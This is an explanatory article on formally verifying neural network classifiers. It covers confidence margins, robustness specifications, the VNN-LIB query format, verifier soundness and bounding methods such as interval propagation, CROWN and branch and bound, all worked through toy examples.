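# Guaranteed confidence margins for classifiers, and how far the specifications behind them can be trusted

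## What it means to guarantee a classifier's confidence

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might assign a photograph to a type of road sign, or a scan to a diagnosis. Many classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled examples, and engineers mostly judge them by how often they classify new examples correctly. That is not enough for some uses. Someone putting a network into a car or an aircraft may want to know that its decision holds, by a clear margin, over a whole range of untested inputs. A mathematical proof can sometimes establish this, and neural network verification is the field that looks for such proofs. It grew out of formal methods, the older practice of proving that chips and programs do what their designers specified.

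### From an input to a decision

A network takes its input as a list of numbers, which for an image are the pixel values, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights and adds learned constants. In the most common design, it then replaces every negative result with zero, an operation called a ReLU. The last layer outputs one raw score per class, called a *logit*, which has no fixed scale. The classifier picks the class with the largest logit.

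People usually want something that looks like a probability, so a function called *softmax* turns the logits into confidences that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Take a sign classifier with three classes and a photograph of a stop sign:

| Class | Logit | e to that power | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.786 |
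| yield | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.175 |
| speed limit | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.039 |

The classifier chooses "stop" with confidence 0.786, a figure calculated from its three logits. Doubling all three would raise the confidence to 0.950 for the same photograph and the same decision. The confidence therefore need not match how often the classifier is right, and in practice it often doesn't (the problem of calibration).

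The *margin* of a class is its logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. For "stop" that is 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5, and for "yield" it is −1.5. A class has a positive margin exactly when it wins. The margin also puts a floor under the confidence. Write z_i for the logit of class i and p_y for the confidence in class y. Dividing the softmax fraction through by its own numerator gives

p_y = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(z_y − z_i))), with the sum running over the other classes.

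Every gap in that sum is at least as large as the margin m, so with K classes the confidence is at least 1 / (1 + (K − 1)·exp(−m)). For three classes and a margin of 1.5, this lower bound is 0.691. The actual confidence, 0.786, is higher because "speed limit" trails by 3.0, not 1.5. Guaranteeing a margin therefore also guarantees a minimum confidence, so the proof can use the logits without dealing with the exponentials.

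### The guarantee as a minimum

The guarantee concerns the worst case. Let X be the set of admissible inputs, y the class that ought to win and δ the smallest margin that the user will accept. The claim is then

min over x in X of [ z_y(x) − max over i ≠ y of z_i(x) ] > δ.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) uses the most common version. Its X is a small box around one labelled image, within which each pixel value may change by at most a radius ε. Its δ is zero, so the classifier only has to keep the same decision throughout the box, whereas a guarantee about confidence requires a δ greater than zero.

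To see why the minimum matters, suppose that a single brightness setting t, running from −1 to 1, produces every admissible version of the stop-sign photograph, and that the logits are 4.0 − 0.5t for "stop", 2.5 + 0.4t for "yield" and 1.0 + 2.0t for "speed limit". At t = 0 these are the numbers in the table. At t = 1 they are 3.5, 2.9 and 3.0, so the margin falls to its minimum of 0.5. The nearest rival is now "speed limit", which trailed "stop" by 3.0 in the original photograph. The classifier therefore meets a requirement of δ = 0 but fails one of δ = 1, even though the margin exceeds 1 at more than three quarters of the brightness settings.

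The toy case is easy because the logits follow straight lines, so the worst point is at an end of the range. Real networks are not linear overall. According to the online guide *The Verification Problem*, a network with k ReLUs can divide its input space into as many as 2^k regions, each with a different linear rule, and the worst point can be in any of them.

### What testing leaves open

Test accuracy is the share of a finite list of examples that the classifier gets right. It can be very high even when the claim above is false, as Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) show with a small example in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network on 5,000 points to tell whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve, and it reached an accuracy of more than 99 per cent. They then took a square extending one unit each way from the point (3.59, 1.11) and checked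 nine points in it, the centre and eight around it. The network put all nine in the same class, but the class changes elsewhere in the square, between the sampled points. Their tool found the change only after they moved the search into the network's first hidden layer.

High confidence at the original input does not protect against small changes to it either. The same researchers started with a picture of a speed-limit-80 sign that their network classified correctly with confidence 0.999964. Within seconds, their tool produced a slightly altered version that the network classified as a speed-limit-30 sign with confidence 0.99.

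An altered input of this kind is an *adversarial example*, and an attack is a program that searches for one, typically by changing the input step by step in whatever direction shrinks the margin. A successful attack refutes the guarantee, but after a failed attack the guarantee may still be false, because the attack may have missed an adversarial example. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify ten chosen inputs each while classifying everything nearby correctly. They then ran strong attacks, one of them with 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 steps each. The attacks found nothing in 206 of the 260 regions searched, although every region contained a misclassified input. On the two networks where the researchers measured it, the planted inputs lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from the decision boundary, in data that ran from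 −1 to 1. Because the researchers designed the training to hide the flaw, the result doesn't estimate how often attacks miss adversarial examples in ordinary networks, but it does show that even strong attacks can fail when a guarantee is false.

### Verifiers and what their verdicts cover

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove the claim for all of X or to find an input in X that violates it. It returns "proved", "violated" or "unknown". A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false claim as proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the claim.

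The stop sign, whose true minimum margin was 0.5, illustrates the difference. Many verifiers compute a lower bound on the true minimum. If a fast, crude method gives a bound of 0.2, the margin must be positive. If it gives −0.3, the user can't tell whether the decision flips somewhere or the bound is just loose. Such a verifier is sound but incomplete. A complete verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each of them until it has a proof or a real counterexample. That can take a very long time because the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. In practice, complete verifiers run under a time limit and sometimes return "unknown" too.

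Soundness matters more than completeness to anyone who relies on the answer, and the scoring of the field's annual competition reflects that. A tool gets 10 points for a correct verdict, nothing for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, they put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, because they can check a counterexample by running the network once but have no such quick check for a verdict of "proved".

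A verifier can use a sound method and still have bugs in its code. When Zhou and colleagues ran established tools on their rigged networks, three of the tools reported proofs where a known counterexample existed. On one network, α,β-CROWN, which later won the 2026 competition, reported proofs for all nine rigged regions. The bug was in a software library that it shared with another tool, NeuralSAT, and the library's developers have since fixed it.

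Most proofs are *local guarantees*, which cover the inputs near one given example. Researchers summarise many of them as *certified accuracy*, the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved it will still classify correctly over the stated input set. Kaulen and colleagues report results for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One of their networks classifies 81.96 per cent of the unaltered test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 64.11 per cent for pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range. For changes of up to 8/255, another network's figures are 54.18 and 35.27 per cent. Both networks were trained to make proof easy, and the figures are still a little too high because the researchers tuned the training on the same test images. They did this to match common practice, which they call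 "clearly problematic", and they show that tuning on separate images gives worse results.

The gap of almost 18 points in the first pair includes images for which a harmful change exists and others for which the verifier may have run out of its 1,000 seconds. Certified accuracy therefore errs on the low side, provided that the verifier is sound. It also describes only the test images, because each proof covers only the box around its own image. The verifier has to be run again for a new photograph.

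A *global guarantee* would cover every input in the domain. A useful one cannot simply require a positive margin everywhere, because the decision has to change somewhere on any continuous path from a picture of a stop sign to a picture of a yield sign, and the margin is zero at that point.

### Where the requirement comes from

All this takes for granted that somebody has written down what the classifier must do. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that they first released in July 2016 and have revised since, treat this as one obstacle in a larger programme. They call the programme Verified AI and define its goal as AI-based systems with "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness with respect to mathematically-specified requirements". Their starting point is the standard scheme of formal methods, in which a verifier takes three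 inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. It answers yes or no, and a "no" normally comes with a counterexample. For a margin guarantee the system is the trained network, the environment is the set of admissible inputs, and the property is the condition on the margin. (The later proposals under the name Guaranteed Safe AI keep a similar division.)

The five challenges are the places where the scheme strains once the system has learned its behaviour from data:

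- Nobody can list all the relevant variables of an environment such as rush-hour traffic, let alone everything that might happen in it.
- For many learned components, nobody knows how to write the specification.
- Networks are hard to model even when frozen, and some systems go on learning after the proof.
- The proof engines have to scale up, and to handle quantities and probabilities where the older ones mostly handled yes-or-no properties.
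- Designers have no established method for building such systems correct from the start, with verification as part of the design.

The lack of a specification is the most serious challenge for a classifier. Seshia and his co-authors ask what the specification would be for the module in a car that tells humans from other objects. They advise specifying the whole car instead, by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. That requirement doesn't mention any learned component. This is good advice where there is a whole system to reason about, but most of the difficulty remains, because a proof that the car keeps its distance will still need some premise about what the module does. Seshia and his co-authors do allow for an approximate specification of the module, inferred from its behaviour, as an aid to testing.

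Huang and colleagues still verify the component, but they check a different property. They wrote that image classification has no formal specification "in the usual sense", since the ideal is to give the label that a human would give, and nobody has a formula for that. So they take one image, mark out a region around it small enough that a human would give every image in it the same label, and require the network's class to stay constant throughout. The user supplies the region and the kinds of change to consider, such as scratches or a different camera angle. The method relies on human judgement only for the assumption that the region is small enough, and the rest is mathematics. The proof covers the whole region only if the steps of the search are so fine that the class cannot change between one and the next. The nine points in the square were too far apart to meet this condition.

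Stability near a labelled example became the usual stand-in for correctness, but it is a weak one. Under a literal reading of the 2016 definition, a network is safe on an image of a stop sign even if it classifies every image in the surrounding region as "yield". Kaulen and colleagues, like most later researchers, fix y as the true label, which rules this out for labelled test images but not for a photograph taken on the road, which has no label yet.

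A margin guarantee depends on the network, the admissible inputs, the output condition and the verifier, and a change to any of them calls for a new proof. The network means one exact set of weights. Even with the weights fixed, the proof may not match the running network, because many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers while a running network rounds. Ladner and colleagues note that such numerical details can change the verdict on an input very close to the boundary. The choice of admissible inputs can decide the result by itself. On a network for handwritten digits, Huang and colleagues' tool reported safety when it could alter up to 40 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer, but for most images it found a class change within 100. The output condition includes the label as well as δ, and someone has to justify both. The verifier can also have bugs. The one that affected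 α,β-CROWN came from the library's assumption that, in layers that average small patches of an image, the step between patches always equals the patch size. The library gave no warning when it didn't.

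## Writing the requirement: which inputs, and how large a margin

Whoever writes a requirement first chooses the input set and then the condition that the outputs must meet on it.

### The input set

The simplest choice is a *norm ball*, which contains every input within a distance ε of a given example. Its shape depends on how distance is measured. Under the L∞ norm, every pixel may change independently by up to ε, which gives the small box from the previous section. Under the L1 norm, the sizes of the changes may total at most ε, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest stay the same. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance.

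Specifying a norm ball takes only an example and a number, and its uniformity makes results easy to compare across networks. But few real disturbances fit its shape. If you rotate a photograph of a stop sign by two degrees, pixels along the edge of the sign can change from red to the color of the sky, while most others barely change. A norm ball big enough to contain the rotated photograph also contains a huge number of pictures covered in noise, and the proof has to hold for those too.

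When the inputs are physical quantities, an engineer can give a range for each one. Ladner and colleagues' competition includes ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu selects the advice with the smallest output, so anyone computing a margin has to reverse the signs. Each network takes five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft, and the requirements limit those numbers to ranges. Ranges like these can cover a whole operating condition rather than only the inputs close to one recorded case, and an engineer can check them against the design documents. They may also include combinations of values that never occur together.

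For rotation, lighting or weather, it makes more sense to describe the cause of the change than the pixels. The stop-sign example did this with the brightness setting t, and varying that one number produced every admissible picture. Engineers put the step that produces the picture in front of the classifier as extra layers and verify the two as one network, whose input is the setting. That step can be a trained generative model. One benchmark in the competition joins a classifier of handwritten digits to a model that shears the digit sideways, and the admissible inputs are a ball in that model's small internal space. The proof then covers only the pictures that the generative model can produce, so the user has to trust that model too.

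Some benchmarks convert such a set back into a box. For MetaRoom, a collection of indoor scenes, researchers worked out the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes as the camera shifts by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A proof over that box covers every picture from the moving camera, but a reported violation may be a picture that no camera position would give. For text, the safeNLP benchmark starts from a sentence, generates rewordings with the same meaning, and turns each into a list of 30 numbers. The input set is the smallest box that contains those lists, so a rewording that wasn't generated may fall outside it. A verifier can't check whether any of these sets matches the inputs the classifier will receive in use.

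### The output condition

The obvious condition is that the class stays the same. *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) sets out several alternatives in one notation, most of which involve the softmax confidence. In the table, x* is the original input, c(x) is the network's chosen class for x, y is c(x*), p_i(x) is the confidence in class i, and T_k(x) is the set of the k classes with the largest logits. The last column applies each condition to the stop sign, whose confidence runs from 0.913 at t = −1 through 0.786 in the original photograph to 0.464 at t = 1.

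| Robustness | Condition for every x in X | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| standard | c(x) = y | holds |
| relaxed | c(x) = y, or the winning confidence at x is below τ | holds for any τ |
| strong | if p_y(x*) ≥ τ₁, then c(x) = y and p_y(x) > τ₂ | fails for τ₁ = 0.7, τ₂ = 0.5 |
| smooth | −τ < p_y(x) − p_y(x*) < τ | fails for τ = 0.1 |
| top-k | T_k(x) = T_k(x*) | fails for k = 2 |

Relaxed robustness allows a wrong class if the network's confidence in it is below a threshold. In an example from Afzal and colleagues, a network correctly classifies a picture of an aeroplane with 91.37 per cent confidence. A pixel change of at most 0.007 turns the answer into "automobile", but with only 22.13 per cent confidence. Standard robustness fails on this picture, while relaxed robustness with a threshold of 90 per cent holds. The condition suits a system in which a person checks every low-confidence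 answer. But a network whose confidence never reaches the threshold satisfies the condition on every input, however many mistakes it makes.

Strong robustness is the condition closest to a guaranteed margin. A picture of a ship in the same paper keeps its class throughout the input set, so standard robustness holds. But the confidence drops from 96.17 to 22.21 per cent, so strong robustness with a floor of 30 per cent fails. Strong robustness can also hold trivially, because nothing needs to be proved when the original confidence is below τ₁.

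Smoothness limits how far the confidence can move in either direction, so a large enough rise also violates it. It doesn't require the class to stay the same. With two classes, a drop in confidence from 0.52 to 0.48 changes the decision but still satisfies smoothness for τ = 0.1. A user who wants a stable decision has to add that requirement separately.

Top-k robustness requires the k leading classes to stay the same but lets their order change. In one of the paper's examples, the network takes a handwritten 7 for a 9 after a small change. Standard robustness fails, but top-2 robustness holds because 7 and 9 are still the two leading classes. In the stop sign example, standard robustness holds because "stop" ranks first at every brightness setting, but top-2 robustness fails because "speed limit" has overtaken "yield" for second place at t = 1. A relaxed version requires the sets to match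 for only one k up to a chosen maximum, and that k may differ from input to input. In the affinity version, the matching set must also lie within a group of classes that the user has declared interchangeable, such as deer, dog and horse.

### From a confidence threshold to a logit gap

People find it natural to ask for 80 per cent confidence, but most verifiers work with linear conditions on the logits, so the threshold has to become a logit gap. The conversion starts from the lower bound in the previous section. With K classes and a margin of m,

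p_y ≥ 1 / (1 + (K − 1)·exp(−m)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to the threshold τ and solving for m gives the gap that is enough:

δ = ln( (K − 1) · τ / (1 − τ) ).

For ten classes, a margin above ln(9 × 0.8 / 0.2) = ln 36, or about 3.58, guarantees a confidence above 80 per cent.

A margin below ln 36, about 3.58, doesn't prove that the confidence is below 80 per cent. With a margin of 3, the confidence is 69 per cent if all nine rivals tie for second place, and close to 95 per cent if eight of them are far behind the ninth. Dropping every rival except the nearest from the softmax sum makes the fraction larger, which gives an upper bound on the confidence of 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). At m = ln 36 this bound is 36/37, so a margin below 3.58 shows only that the confidence is no higher than about 97.3 per cent. The confidence is certain to be 80 per cent or less only when the margin is at most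 ln 4, about 1.39.

The grey zone between 1.39 and 3.58 comes from the other classes. To be safe, the conversion has to assume that every rival is as strong as the runner-up, and each additional class adds another term of that size to the sum. The width of the zone is ln(K − 1) logits. It vanishes for two classes and keeps growing, if slowly:

| Classes | Gap that proves 80% confidence | Highest confidence possible at that gap |
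|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 10 | 3.58 | 97.3% |
| 43 | 5.12 | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 8.29 | 99.97% |

For a classifier with a thousand classes, a requirement of 80 per cent confidence can become much stricter in practice. A user can avoid this by stating the margin δ directly in logits, but logits have no fixed scale, so the number is harder to justify to anyone else.

Relaxed robustness needs the conversion in the other direction, because it allows errors made with low confidence. Afzal and colleagues use the gap ln(τ / (1 − τ)), which is 1.39 for 80 per cent whatever the number of classes. Any answer that leads by less than this has a confidence below 80 per cent, but an answer that leads by more may still have a low confidence, down to 4/13 or about 31 per cent with ten classes. A verifier can therefore report as a violation an error that the original requirement allows. Running the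 network on the reported input shows its actual confidence, but if the error turns out to be allowed, the requirement is still neither proved nor refuted.

### Turning the condition into layers

Standard robustness suits verifiers because it splits into one minimisation for each rival class, as in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). Strong robustness only raises the target from zero to δ. Relaxed robustness is more complicated because it requires that either y beats every other class or no class leads all the others by the gap. This mixes "and" with "or" at several levels, while most leading verifiers are optimised for a plain list of conditions joined by one or the other.

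Afzal and colleagues' solution is to leave the verifier alone and add layers to the network. For strong robustness, one extra layer computes

s = Σ ReLU(δ − (z_y − z_i)), with the sum running over the other classes.

Each term is zero when y leads class i by at least δ and positive when it doesn't. The total, s, is zero exactly when every lead is at least δ, so the verifier only has to prove that a single number never exceeds zero. With δ = 1, the stop sign at t = 0 has leads of 1.5 and 3.0, so s is 0. At t = 1 the leads are 0.6 and 0.5, so s is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, which violates the requirement.

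An "or" also works as a sum of ReLUs, but a positive total means true, while for an "and" zero means true, so one can't feed directly into the other. Between levels, the researchers invert the signal by subtracting it from a constant, and they allow a small tolerance η, set at 0.0001 in their experiments. The number of added neurons grows in proportion to the length of the condition, whereas rewriting the condition as one long list of alternatives can make it exponentially longer. A proof for the extended network always carries over to the original requirement. A counterexample may miss the converted condition by up to 2η, though the researchers report seeing none that did.

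They tested the method on what they count as 8,870 benchmarks, made by running 458 standard robustness problems under different conditions and thresholds: 90 on handwritten digits, 305 on CIFAR-10, 45 on German road signs and 18 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On the digit networks, α,β-CROWN with the extra layers timed out less often than Marabou, a verifier that accepts complicated conditions directly. Much of that difference may be because α,β-CROWN is the faster tool. In a fairer comparison, Marabou also did better with the added layers than with the condition written out. Marabou ran out of memory on many of the larger networks, so the comparison covers only the digit networks.

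The ImageNet network is the largest, with 138 million parameters. Of its 18 problems, 11 timed out at every confidence threshold, so the method can run on a network of that size but leaves most cases unsettled. On CIFAR-10, the share of problems proved fell from 72 per cent for standard robustness to 51 per cent for the relaxed form of top-2 robustness, even though the relaxed form holds whenever standard robustness does. The share fell because timeouts rose from 13 to 39 per cent. For anyone who needs only one of the weaker conditions, it is probably better to try proving the standard one first.

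The confidence thresholds also had very different effects on different networks. The digit networks gave every original image a confidence below 57.5 per cent, the value of τ₁ in the main experiment, so all 90 of their problems passed strong robustness with nothing to prove. When the researchers lowered τ₁ to 22 per cent and set the floor at 17 or 20, every problem that still had something to prove was violated. The road-sign networks gave every original image a confidence of 100 per cent. The verifier found violations in 42 of their 45 problems and timed out on the other three, and raising the relaxed threshold as far as 98 per cent didn't change these results. In one case, a pixel change of 5/255 turned a speed limit of 80 into one of 120, with 99.99 per cent confidence. A threshold that leaves nothing to prove on one network can therefore fail on almost every problem on another, so it's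 worth checking the confidences on ordinary inputs before choosing one.

### Writing it down: VNN-LIB

The field's common format for requirements is VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file is a query that goes to the verifier together with the network, which sits in a separate file in a format called ONNX. The query describes a counterexample, so its author has to write the opposite of the requirement. "Unsatisfiable" then means that the requirement is proved. For the stop sign with δ = 1, the main part of a query in version 2.0 could read:

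```
(declare-network sign
  (declare-input  t real [1])
  (declare-output z real [3]))
(assert (>= t[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= t[0] 1.0))
(assert (or (<= (- z[0] z[1]) 1.0)
            (<= (- z[0] z[2]) 1.0)))
```

The last assertion is true when "stop" leads either rival by 1 or less. The verifier should answer "satisfiable" and return a setting such as t = 1. If the negation mistakenly used "and" instead of "or", a counterexample would need both leads to be 1 or less at the same brightness. If the settings ran only up to 0.7, no such point would exist, and the verifier would correctly prove that "stop" always leads at least one rival by more than 1, when the requirement was that it lead both by that much.

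Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list the flaws in version 1.0. It had no formal grammar, so tools developed incompatible dialects. It assumed one network with one input and one output. It gave no way to state whether numbers were exact reals or the rounded ones that computers use, and it never defined what a query meant mathematically. The sources disagree on whether it could express a margin. Ladner and colleagues write that it lacked linear arithmetic constraints, which a condition such as z₀ − z₁ ≤ 3.58 needs, while Roy and colleagues say it had the same arithmetic as version 2.0. Without a formal grammar, whether a margin could be expressed may well have depended on the tool.

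Version 2.0 defines the grammar and the meaning. A query can now involve several networks, several inputs and outputs, and values inside a network. It also declares number types. The type "real", used above, explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as if it computed with exact numbers, with the acknowledged risk that the result may be wrong for the network as it runs. Queries can use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so a confidence threshold still needs converting into a gap unless softmax is a layer of the network. ONNX has no formal semantics yet and keeps changing, so Roy and colleagues stress recording the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions with every result.

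*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025, along with ready-made parsers. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 query, though tools reverted to version 1.0 for anything they didn't recognise.

### Using a second network as the requirement

Queries about two networks allow a different sort of requirement. Engineers often *prune* a network before they deploy it, removing weights to make it smaller and faster, and then retrain it. If they trust the original, they can require the new network to agree with it, without defining what a correct classification is.

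Two networks can produce nearly the same logits and still choose different classes when the top two logits are close. Requiring the same class everywhere usually can't be met on a large input set, because pruning almost always changes some decisions. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and Janzen (2025) propose an intermediate requirement that the new network choose the same class wherever the original has a confidence of at least τ. Their tool, VeryDiff, tracks the difference between the two networks layer by layer instead of analysing each one separately and comparing the results.

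VeryDiff uses confidence to select which inputs to check and mustn't leave out any that meet the threshold, so it converts the threshold with the smaller gap, ln(τ / (1 − τ)). With ten classes and a threshold of 80 per cent, the check covers every input the original network classifies with at least that confidence, plus some with confidences down to about 31 per cent. These extra inputs can make a proof fail, but they can't make the check prove a false claim. At 99 per cent, the lowest confidence included is about 92 per cent, so the conversion is much tighter at high thresholds.

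The researchers tested this on networks that classify sprays of particles from collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where strict time limits make small networks attractive. The input sets were boxes with sides measured in standard deviations of the data, rather than small balls around examples. VeryDiff proved 77 queries and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On queries both solved, VeryDiff had a median speedup of 324.5. Its advantage may shrink when the weights of the two networks differ more, and α,β-CROWN is better at finding counterexamples. For three networks, both tools ended up with a threshold of 1 − 10⁻⁷, so those guarantees cover only inputs that the original network classifies with almost complete confidence.

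The new network repeats the original's confident mistakes, because the proof of agreement covers those inputs too. The proof also doesn't guarantee the new network a margin. When the original's top class leads by the required gap, the new network only has to choose the same class, however small its own lead.

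## Computing the smallest margin of a trained network

A written requirement still leaves the verifier to find the smallest margin over all admissible inputs, or at least a number that the margin provably never goes below. The methods for this trade speed against tightness, and a network small enough to check by hand makes the trade visible. It has one input z, between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs. The logit of the right class is ReLU(z + 0.5) + 0.1, and the logit of its only rival is ReLU(z). The margin is therefore

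m(z) = ReLU(z + 0.5) − ReLU(z) + 0.1.

When z is below −0.5, both ReLUs output zero and the margin is 0.1. As z rises from −0.5 to 0, only ReLU(z + 0.5) grows, and the margin climbs to 0.6. Above 0, both grow at the same rate, so the margin stays at 0.6. The true minimum is therefore 0.1, so a requirement of δ = 0 holds. This minimum is easy to read off a graph, but that method is not feasible for a network with a million ReLUs.

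### Intervals

*Interval bound propagation* computes the lowest and highest possible value of every number in the network, layer by layer. At a layer of weights, the lowest output is calculated from the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero.

In the example, z + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1.5, while ReLU(z) lies between 0 and 1. The lowest margin these ranges allow is 0 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9. No input produces this margin, because ReLU(z + 0.5) is 0 only when z is at most −0.5, and ReLU(z) is 1 only when z is 1. The bound is too low because it treats the two ReLUs as independent, although both depend on the same z.

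The interval calculation takes little compute, but its looseness compounds with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured this incidentally in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. They split a tighter calculation across two graphics cards and, to reduce communication between the cards, used intervals for some of the hidden layers. On a digit classifier with four layers of 256 neurons, this changed the lower bounds by up to 5.64. With six layers the change reached 792, which makes the bound worthless.

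### Linear bounds

CROWN, the method at the core of α,β-CROWN, keeps the connection to z by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of constants. A ReLU needs this only if it is *unstable*, meaning that its input x can take either sign. If x runs from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, then

λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), for any slope λ between 0 and 1.

Both ReLUs in the example are unstable. A lower bound on the margin needs the lower line for ReLU(z + 0.5), which enters with a plus sign, and the upper line for ReLU(z), which enters with a minus. The upper line is (z + 1)/2, so

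m(z) ≥ λ(z + 0.5) − (z + 1)/2 + 0.1 = (λ − 0.5)z + 0.5λ − 0.4.

The right-hand side is a straight line in z, so its lowest value is at one end of the range. For a deep network, CROWN finds a linear bound by working backwards from the output. It replaces each layer's values with linear bounds in terms of the previous layer's values until only the original inputs remain. It first needs the range of every hidden neuron, which it can compute with interval arithmetic or by running the same procedure on the network up to that neuron's layer.

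Any slope λ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. A slope of 1, which matches the slope of ReLU(z + 0.5) over three quarters of its range, gives a bound of −0.4. The optimised form, α-CROWN, tunes the slope of every unstable neuron by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Stopping the search early may leave the bound looser, but it is still sound. Here the best slope is 0.5, which cancels the terms in z and gives a bound of −0.15.

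The tools CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, which belong to the same family. A zonotope represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1, so that common parts can cancel. The standard zonotope rule for a ReLU gives −0.275 on the example.

Tuning cannot raise the bound above −0.15. At z = −0.5, the upper line gives 0.25 for ReLU(z), whose true value is 0, and that error alone is larger than the true margin of 0.1.

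### What "unknown" means

A verifier that stops here returns "unknown", as with the loose bound on the stop sign. An attack would add an upper bound on the minimum margin. Running the network at z = −1 gives a margin of 0.1, so the minimum lies between −0.15 and 0.1. That run would refute a requirement of δ = 0.2, but δ = 0 remains undecided.

In practice, users should count "unknown" as not proved and find out why the tool returned it. The tool may have run out of time or memory, or the network may contain an operation that the tool doesn't support. If the bound was too loose, a method that uses more computation may tighten it enough. A smaller input set may also help. With z running only from −1 to 0.2, the best linear bound rises to about 0.017, which is enough for a proof, but the proof covers only that smaller set.

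### Branch and bound

The case-splitting that makes a verifier complete usually takes the form of *branch and bound*. Splitting the example at z = 0 settles the sign of the input to ReLU(z). On the left half, ReLU(z) is zero, and the lower line with slope 0 gives m(z) ≥ 0.1. On the right half, both ReLUs are stable, so the linear bound is exact and equals (z + 0.5) − z + 0.1 = 0.6. The smaller bound, 0.1, holds over the whole range, which proves the property. It is also the true minimum, since the network attains it at z = −1.

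Tight bounds still matter after a split. Plain intervals on the right half give 0.5 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.4, so they need one more cut, at 0.5, to succeed. Looser bounds create more cases, and the number of cases can double with each level of splitting.

For a network with few inputs, such as the five of ACAS Xu, cutting the input ranges works well. An image has thousands of inputs, so verifiers usually split on a hidden neuron instead, with one case assuming that the neuron's input is negative and the other that it isn't. The hard part is making the bound use that assumption. In the case z + 0.5 ≥ 0, ReLU(z + 0.5) is z + 0.5. With the old upper line for ReLU(z), the margin is at least 0.5z + 0.1, whose lowest value over the full range is −0.4. But that value occurs at z = −1, which the case excludes. β-CROWN subtracts β(z + 0.5) from the bound, for some β ≥ 0. This term is never negative within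 the case, so the lower bound remains valid there. With β = 0.5, it improves from −0.4 to −0.15. Recomputing the range of z as −0.5 to 1 also tightens the line over ReLU(z), and the bound becomes 0.1.

β-CROWN tunes these multipliers together with the slopes, which spares it from solving a separate optimisation problem for every case. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the library underneath can bound up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass on a graphics card. The program drops a case as soon as its bound exceeds δ, so it can finish without ever computing the exact minimum. A user who wants to know the largest margin that can be guaranteed has to repeat the query with different values of δ.

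### Exact encodings

Another route hands the network to a general-purpose solver as a set of exact constraints. In a *mixed-integer* encoding, each unstable ReLU gets a switch a that must be 0 or 1. For input x, output y and range l to u, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a).

With a = 0 the constraints force y = 0, and with a = 1 they force y = x. The solver then minimises the margin subject to all the constraints. The example needs two switches, and three of their four settings are possible. The fourth, with ReLU(z + 0.5) off and ReLU(z) on, would require z to be both below −0.5 and above 0. The minimum margin is again 0.1. If the switches could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would describe the same region as the straight lines above, and the minimum would be −0.15. Solvers start from that relaxed version and branch on the switches, so the method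 is closer to branch and bound than its name suggests.

A *satisfiability* encoding turns the problem into the yes-or-no question of whether any input has a margin of δ or less. Each ReLU becomes a logical "or" between its two cases. NeuralSAT borrows a technique from logic solvers, which record every contradictory combination they meet. Once it has found that "off, on" is impossible in the example, it never tries that pair again. In a large network, one such record can rule out a great many cases. Marabou instead adds up how much a candidate solution violates the ReLU rules and tries to reduce that sum to zero.

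Exact encodings benefit from tight ranges, because small values of l and u leave the solver less to search. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes RefineZono, a tool that computes ranges with mixed-integer programming for the early layers, linear programming, which takes less computation, for the next few, and zonotopes for the rest. If the result is inconclusive, RefineZono can put all the ranges into a full mixed-integer problem, which makes the method complete. α,β-CROWN does something similar for smaller networks.

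| Method | Bound on the example | Where people use it |
|---|---|---|
| intervals | −0.9 | inside training; quick ranges for hidden neurons |
| CROWN, slope 1 | −0.4 | first pass, including on large networks |
| α-CROWN | −0.15 | when the first pass falls short |
| branch and bound | 0.1 | when linear bounds leave the case open |
| mixed-integer or satisfiability | 0.1 | small networks and hard leftovers |

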